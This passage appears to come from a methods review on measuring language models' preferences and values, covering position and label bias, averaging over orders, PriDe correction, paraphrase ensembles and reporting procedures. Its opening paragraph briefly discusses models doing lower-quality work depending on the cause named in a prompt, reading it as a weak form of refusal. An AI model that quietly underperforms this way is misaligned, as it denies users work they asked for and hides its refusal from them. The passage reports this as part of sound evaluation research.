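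Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices should not count as evidence that a preference has any incentive value. The experiment supports this for writing quality, but the contrast between outcomes may have been too weak to support a broader conclusion. In three of the four areas, even the less preferred outcome saved lives. A conscientious translator would not do worse work because the fee went to a hospital in a country they favoured less, and a model that did so would worry its developers. The result for harmful outcomes shows that the stakes mentioned in a prompt can affect quality. However, developers had probably trained the models to reject the harmful causes that Zhou and Ackerman chose. Since outright refusals were removed, the remaining effect may have been a weaker form of refusal rather than a lack of motivation.

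Preferences may show up more readily in behaviour that resembles a choice. Zhou and Ackerman describe a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and pattern of refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. Advising someone where to donate resembles choosing between two outcomes much more than writing a better incident report does.

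## Experiments that try to remove the effects by averaging and correction

Even a researcher who only wants to predict a model's forced choices has to deal with the effects of labels, positions and wordings on the answers. The usual remedy is to ask each item in several versions and average the answers. How well this works depends on what is averaged and which versions are included.

### Two options in both orders

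Suppose a model prefers outcome X to outcome Y by 0.5 log-odds, which corresponds to choosing X 62% of the time. Suppose also that being listed first adds 2 to an outcome's log-odds. Permutation averaging means asking the question in both orders and combining the answers.

| | X listed first | X listed second | Average | Implied preference for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of X | 2.5 | -1.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
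| Probability of X | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Averaging the log-odds recovers the true preference, because the bias adds 2 in one order and subtracts 2 in the other. Averaging the probabilities doesn't fully cancel the bias. It raises the probability of X by 30 percentage points when X comes first but lowers it by 44 when X comes second, because a probability has less room to move near 100%. Both averages favour X, and with two options and a constant bias they always agree on the direction. But the average probability of 0.55 understates the strength of the preference, since it corresponds to log-odds of 0.21, less than half the true value.

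The shrinkage is also uneven. With the same bias, a preference of 4 log-odds comes out as 2.7. A preference that is really eight times as strong as another would therefore look about thirteen times as strong. This hardly affects a ranking, but it does affect anything calculated from the strengths, such as the exchange rates between lives.

Log-odds are harder to obtain when a commercial model returns only text. If the model chooses X with 92% probability, ten sampled answers will all be X about 45% of the time, and the log-odds of ten out of ten are infinite. A common fix is to add half an answer to each option's count, which turns ten against zero into 10.5 against 0.5. Plain averaging avoids infinities but needs many answers. In the example, it takes about 75 in each order before a 95% interval around 0.55 excludes an even split. At temperature 0, the model picks whichever option is listed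 first in both orders, so the average is an exact tie.

Asking about each pair in both orders takes two calls and cancels any pull towards "A" or towards the first position, so the four-version design is needed only to tell the two apart. With many pairs, randomising the order of each one can be enough. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, did this when asking eight models which of two films they preferred. Each model made 20,000 choices among 200 films, so the average film appeared in 200 of them. A preference for the first option then favours a film about as often as it counts against it. The ranking should hold, although the preference strengths shrink as they do when probabilities are averaged.

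### Every order, rotations or a random sample

The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of options. Rotating the list, by moving the first option to the end each time, requires fewer prompts than testing every order. Four options then appear as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, where the letters stand for the option texts and the printed labels stay in alphabetical order.

| Options | Calls for every order | Calls for rotations |
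|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 7 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged models' answers to census questions over every order of the answer choices for questions with up to six choices, and over at most 5,000 orders for questions with more. For OpenAI's models, they used at most 50 orders because of the cost.

A random sample of orders can be any size, but small samples are unbalanced. With four random orders of four options, a given option never comes first about 32% of the time. Rotating the list puts every option in every position exactly once, but it leaves most neighbours unchanged. B comes directly after A in three of the four rotations. If a model rates an option more favourably after a bad one, rotation will not remove that effect.

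Khan, L and Misri (2026) give evidence in *Bits or permutations?* that averaging over rotations leaves some effect of option order. They gave 1,200 questions with correct answers to two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, and took the most probable letter as the answer. They first compared single orders drawn from two sets, the four rotations of the original list and the four rotations of its reverse. The smaller model's answer differed in 41.6% of comparisons and the larger model's in 27.7%. After they averaged each set of four, the two averages still disagreed on 19.3% of the questions for the smaller model and 15.3% for the larger. The method involved no sampling, so random variation between runs cannot explain these disagreements.

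A design from clinical crossover trials also balances which option directly follows which, using the same number of orders as rotation. In the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, each option takes each position once and directly follows each of the others once. It is uncertain whether this would help much. Zheng and colleagues tried other sets of orders that pair every option with every letter once, and these sets removed about as much bias as rotations did, on average over many questions.

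With three or more options, averaging probabilities over rotations can also reverse the apparent preference. Suppose a model prefers X to Y by 0.3 log-odds and never chooses Z. Its letter biases are +2 for the first label, -2 for the second and 0 for the third. In the rotations XYZ, YZX and ZXY, it chooses X with probabilities of 99%, 15% and 15%. The average is 43%, so Y appears to be the favourite. Averaging the log-odds of X against Y gives the correct 0.3, so averaging logarithms is safer for measuring values. Averaging the probabilities over all six orders also makes X the favourite, with 52%.

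Averaging probabilities can also make a real preference look like indifference when the bias is strong, as in the choice between money and a car. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that adjusted survey answers are close to uniform, but they averaged probabilities and their smallest models strongly favoured "A", so some weak preferences may have been lost. Averaging the logarithms of the same probabilities would show how many.

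Averaging can't recover a preference that the model doesn't have. Khan, L and Misri also degraded their models by storing the weights, the numbers that make up a model, in fewer bits. One question was what would be most useful at home during a power failure. With 4-bit weights, the smaller model answered "A" in all four rotations, so it chose the flashlights and batteries only once. They still came first in the average, with 38% against 24% for the runner-up. With 3-bit weights, the model was guessing, and averaging lowered its flip rate only from 75%, the rate for random answers, to 71%.

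In the same experiment, the questions that were sensitive to order in the original smaller model were mostly not those sensitive in its 4-bit version (the correlation was 0.20, against 0.64 for the larger model). A researcher who pilots every item on one version of a model, then reorders only the sensitive ones on another version, could therefore miss many of the items that need reordering.

### Why an agreement scale allows only two orders

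The answers "strongly disagree, disagree, agree, strongly agree" form a scale, and respondents use the order to interpret them. A shuffled list such as "agree, strongly disagree, strongly agree, disagree" is no longer a scale, and a model may handle it differently because it looks odd. Rotation also breaks the scale, since it puts "strongly agree" next to "strongly disagree". Only the original order and its reverse keep neighbouring answers together.

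Averaging over two orders, forward and reversed, removes less of the position effect than averaging over four rotations. With two orders, "strongly agree" appears only in the first and last positions, and "agree" only in the middle two. If being first adds 1 to an answer's log score, averaging the log scores over both orders leaves each extreme answer with a bonus of 0.5 and each moderate answer with none. A model with no opinion would then appear to give 62% of its answers to the two extremes instead of 50%.

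Reversal therefore removes the bias towards agreeing or disagreeing, but leaves a bias towards strong or moderate answers. Researchers can rely on it to study which side a model takes, but to study how extreme its views are they need another check, such as asking first whether the model agrees or disagrees and then how strongly.

### Estimating the letter preference once

Rotating the options in every question multiplies the number of queries by the number of options. To avoid this, Zheng and colleagues proposed PriDe in 2023. It estimates a model's letter preference from a few questions and removes it from the answers to the others. PriDe relies on their formula, which multiplies a prior for the letter by a preference for the text behind it.

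The method first takes a small share of the questions, for example 5%, and asks each one in all its rotations. For each letter $d$ it averages the logarithms of the observed probabilities over the $n$ rotations $I$:

$$P_{\text{prior}}(d) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{I}\log P_{\text{observed}}(d \mid I)\right)$$

Over a full set of rotations, each answer text appears once with each letter. The texts therefore contribute the same total to each letter, and any remaining difference between the letters comes from the prior. PriDe averages these priors over the sampled questions. The model then answers each remaining question once, and PriDe divides each letter's probability by that letter's average prior and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

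In the example with X and Y, the log-odds of answering "A" are 2.5 when X is Option A and 1.5 when Y is. Their average of 2 corresponds to a prior of 88% for "A" and 12% for "B". When X is Option A, the model chooses it with 92% probability. Dividing the model's probabilities by these priors (92 by 88 and 8 by 12) and rescaling the results to sum to 100% gives X its correct 62%.

The correction can change the top answer. In an example in *SATA-BENCH* (2025), the priors for A to D are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the observed probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing each observed probability by its prior gives 1.25, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 (the paper misprints the third figure as 1.0), so the top answer changes from A to B.

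In the original tests on 20 models, PriDe achieved much of the benefit of rotation with little extra computation. Imbalance is again the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters.

| Benchmark and method | Calls per question | Change in imbalance, in points | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, rotations | 4 | -8.6 | +5.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, PriDe | 1.15 | -5.6 | +1.3 |
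| CommonsenseQA, rotations | 5 | -11.2 | +7.9 |
| CommonsenseQA, PriDe | 1.2 | -6.9 | +1.7 |

PriDe reduced imbalance on average, but not in every case. On MMLU, it reduced GPT-3.5's imbalance from 5.5 to 2.8 points but increased that of Llama 2 70B from 4.1 to 5.7. The correction can make results worse for a model that had little bias to begin with if the estimated prior doesn't suit the remaining questions. Priors estimated on one subject mostly worked on others, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different, so Zheng and colleagues recommend estimating the prior again for new material.

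These results are for models from 2023 on questions with correct answers. PriDe is still used as a baseline, for instance in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce the same bias. Nobody appears to have tested PriDe on value items. It needs no answer key, so it could be applied to them, but several of its assumptions look doubtful for value items.

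The most important assumption is that the letter preference is the same for every question. If Mazeika and colleagues are right that GPT-4o answers "A" to express indifference, its preference for "A" is strong on close pairs and absent on clear ones. A single average prior would then correct the close pairs too little and distort the clear ones. The method is also hard to use on agreement scales, because it estimates the prior by rotating the answer options of some questions, and the options on a scale are ordered. A researcher could estimate the prior on unordered items with the same labels, but would have to assume that it also applies to the scale.

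In PriDe, Zheng and colleagues average the probabilities for the questions they rotate, but divide by the prior for the rest. In the X and Y example, averaging gives 55% and division gives 62%. This hardly affects an exam score, because the top answer is the same. In a value study, however, identical preferences would appear to differ in strength depending on which questions the researcher sampled for rotation, so it would be better to correct every question by division.

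Finally, the method needs answer probabilities, which GPT-3.5 did not return, so the researchers estimated them by sampling 100 answers per prompt. For anyone who would otherwise sample only a few answers, this extra sampling cancels out the computation the method avoids.

### Averaging over rewordings

To average over question wordings as well as option orders, researchers use a paraphrase ensemble. They give the model several rewordings of one item and combine its answers into one estimate.

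In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) asked five models whether AI assistants should align with each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory, in settings such as healthcare in India. Each prompt had three parts: the scenario, the value statement with its response options, and the instructions for answering. They made two versions of each part by paraphrasing or reordering, and combined these into eight prompts. The model's rating was the mean of the eight scores, leaving out missing answers.

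This design shows which part of the prompt matters. Each version of each part appears in four prompts, so the effect of changing, for example, the scenario's wording is the difference between two averages of four scores. Reporting only the mean leaves this information out.

The eight prompts are built from parts that each have only two versions, so they are not independent wordings. One of the changes is larger than a paraphrase. Some prompts ask the model directly about a value, following the Schwartz Value Survey, and others ask how it regards a character who holds the value, as in the portrait questionnaire. Combining the prompts therefore covers only two ways of asking about the value itself.

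*ValueCompass* checked stability by running prompts ten times each at a temperature of 0.2, on part of the data, and found less than 5% variance. Random variation between runs is therefore unlikely to be a problem, but the check does not show that the eight prompts produce consistent results.

Near-duplicates add little to an ensemble because they tend to shift the answer in the same direction. If the shifts caused by any two of $p$ prompts have a correlation of $\rho$, the prompts are worth only

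$$p_{\text{effective}} = \frac{p}{1+(p-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

| Prompts | Worth at a correlation of 0.2 | Worth at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

If the effects of different wordings correlate at 0.5, a hundred prompts are barely better than five. The number of prompts in the reliability formula should be the effective number, which accounts for this correlation. Five to ten wordings that differ in vocabulary, sentence structure and layout are a sensible start, and the pilot should measure how strongly their effects correlate before the researcher adds more.

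One way to get varied prompts is to generate far more than needed and discard most of them. In one experiment, *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT to write 10,000 versions of an instruction and kept 100 by deleting those that were too similar to each other. This method uses similarity of text as a proxy for similarity of effect, but two prompts that share almost every word can produce different answers if one asks for a number and the other for text. Deleting near-duplicates also tends to keep the strangest rewordings, which are the most likely to have changed the meaning, so the check on meaning should come after this step.

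### Estimating a hundred prompts from a few answers

Asking 14,000 exam questions in 100 templates would take 1.4 million calls. Maia Polo and colleagues designed PromptEval to estimate the results from a small fraction of them. It spreads the calls so that every template and every question gets about the same number, then fits a model from educational testing:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

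$Y_{ij}$ is 1 if the language model answers question $j$ correctly under template $i$. $\theta_i$ describes how helpful the template is, and $\beta_j$ how hard the question is. The fitted formula predicts the answers that weren't collected. A more elaborate version estimates $\theta_i$ from features of the template, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its meaning, so results from one template inform the estimates for similar ones.

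PromptEval estimates accuracy for every template, so a researcher can find the median or the worst 5%. On three benchmarks, its estimates were accurate with as many model calls as two to four ordinary single-prompt evaluations. Extreme templates needed more calls than typical ones.

The same paper shows that averaging over subjects can hide large differences between templates. Maia Polo and colleagues tested 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. Overall accuracy varied relatively little between templates, but within single subjects the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart for most models. In a separate test, they reworded the instructions for a model that judged the replies of four others, and the judge's ranking of the four changed under 36% of the templates.

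To study values, a researcher could replace "correct" with "agrees". Then $\theta_i$ would measure how strongly a template encourages agreement, and $\beta_j$ how hard a statement is to agree with. The researcher could then estimate, with little compute, the share of political propositions a model accepts under a hundred templates.

The formula would be much less useful for ranking values, because it shifts every item by the same amount in log-odds for a given template. This leaves out the interaction between value and prompt, which is the only prompt effect that can change a ranking. Methods that estimate this interaction separately, such as Messing's, suit rankings better but need more answers for each combination of value and prompt.

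### What an average conceals

Suppose a model rates a value under the eight *ValueCompass* prompts, on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). It answers 1, 1, 2 and 1 to the four direct questions, and -1, 0, -1 and -1 to the four questions about a character. The mean is 0.25, close to neutral, although only one of the eight answers was neutral. A model that answered 0 six times and 1 twice would have the same mean. The two models would behave differently in almost every conversation, but only the spread of their answers would show that they differ.

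Liu and colleagues conducted an eight-prompt survey of age bias that preceded *ValueCompass*. They defend averaging because, for nearly every question, most answers were the same or adjacent. On the few remaining questions, the average may still describe an answer the model rarely gives.

Some survey answers also have no meaningful average. One World Values Survey question asks for the country's most important aim. It codes maintaining order as 1, giving people more say as 2, fighting rising prices as 3 and protecting freedom of speech as 4. If half the prompts produce "order" and the other half "free speech", the average code is 2.5, which lies between two aims the model never chose. For such questions, researchers should average each option's share of the answers.

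The average also depends on which prompts the researcher included. In the example with a mean of 0.25, the two ways of asking have equal weight. With three questions about a character for every direct one, the same model would score -0.25, which is mild disagreement instead of mild agreement. There is no natural population of prompts that determines the right proportion, and Maia Polo and colleagues leave the choice of prompts open. Researchers can fix the set before they see any answers, then report how the estimate changes when each family of wordings is left out. If leaving out one family changes the sign, the study should report both results.

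Gain and loss wordings should not be averaged together. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, GPT-4.1 chose the sure option 100% of the time under one wording and 38% under the other. The average, 69%, describes neither condition, and it would make GPT-4.1 look the same as a model that chose the sure option 69% of the time under both. A researcher testing for framing effects would most want to tell these two models apart. Standardising the probabilities before asking has the same drawback, because it replaces the two wordings with a third and doesn't measure how much the answers depend on wording.

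An option's label or position gives no reason to prefer the outcome it describes, so averaging over labels and positions removes something irrelevant to the question. A change of wording can matter to the question, and the more plausibly it gives a respondent a reason to answer differently, the stronger the case for reporting the versions separately. Separate reporting also makes sense if a model's answers combine several latent orderings, because the averaged ranking may match none of them.

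### A reporting procedure

Researchers can show how much a value study's results depend on its prompts. They fix the wordings and the rules for excluding them in advance, keep gain and loss versions separate, balance the order of the options within each wording, and run every prompt at least twice. Comparing all 190 pairs of 20 outcomes in two orders and five wordings, with two runs of each prompt, takes 3,800 calls.

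The table shows what the report might look like for four values and four wordings. The numbers are invented. Each score is how far the value's rating is from the model's average rating.

| Value | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Estimate | Range over wordings | Average change on rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Self-direction | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
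| Tradition | -0.3 | -0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Power | -1.3 | -1.3 | -1.3 | -1.6 | -1.38 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The estimate is the mean over the wordings, and the range shows how misleading a single wording could have been. The last column is the retest baseline. If scores change by 0.1 on average when the same prompt runs again, four scores that differ only through random variation would typically have a range of about 0.18. The range of 0.8 for tradition is far larger, so its position does depend on the wording. The evidence that wording affects benevolence is much weaker, since its range is 0.3.

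The researcher then counts how many pairs of values keep their order under every wording. Here four of the six do: benevolence, self-direction and tradition always rank above power, and benevolence always ranks above tradition. Self-direction overtakes benevolence under the second wording, and tradition overtakes self-direction under the fourth. The data therefore support the claim that the model puts power last, but not that it puts benevolence first, even though benevolence has the highest average. Listing the stable pairs is more informative than reporting only that four of the six are stable.

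This share falls as researchers add wordings, for the same reason that strict consistency measures do, so researchers should report it with the number of wordings and a baseline. The baseline comes from running one wording four times and counting the pairs that keep their order, which shows how many pairs random variation alone would have removed.

Jee and Shaw followed part of such a procedure in their film study, setting their criteria before the analysis. When they gave a model the same comparison ten times, at least 95% of its answers had to agree on average. Rankings had to have a mean Spearman correlation above 0.80, both across five runs and across three wordings ("prefer", "like more" and "closer to your taste"). As a positive control, they used a fourth wording, a request for a recommendation to a general audience. They expected this to change the ranking, and it did.

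But a threshold of 0.80 is lenient for their list. Of the 200 films, 40 were both acclaimed and commercially successful, 80 were only acclaimed and 80 were only successful. A model that always ranked these three groups in the same order, but shuffled the films within each group at random for each wording, would have an expected correlation of about 0.86 between two wordings. It would pass the test without a stable preference between any two films in the same group. Counting the pairs of films that stay in the same order under every wording, separately within and between groups, would reveal this.
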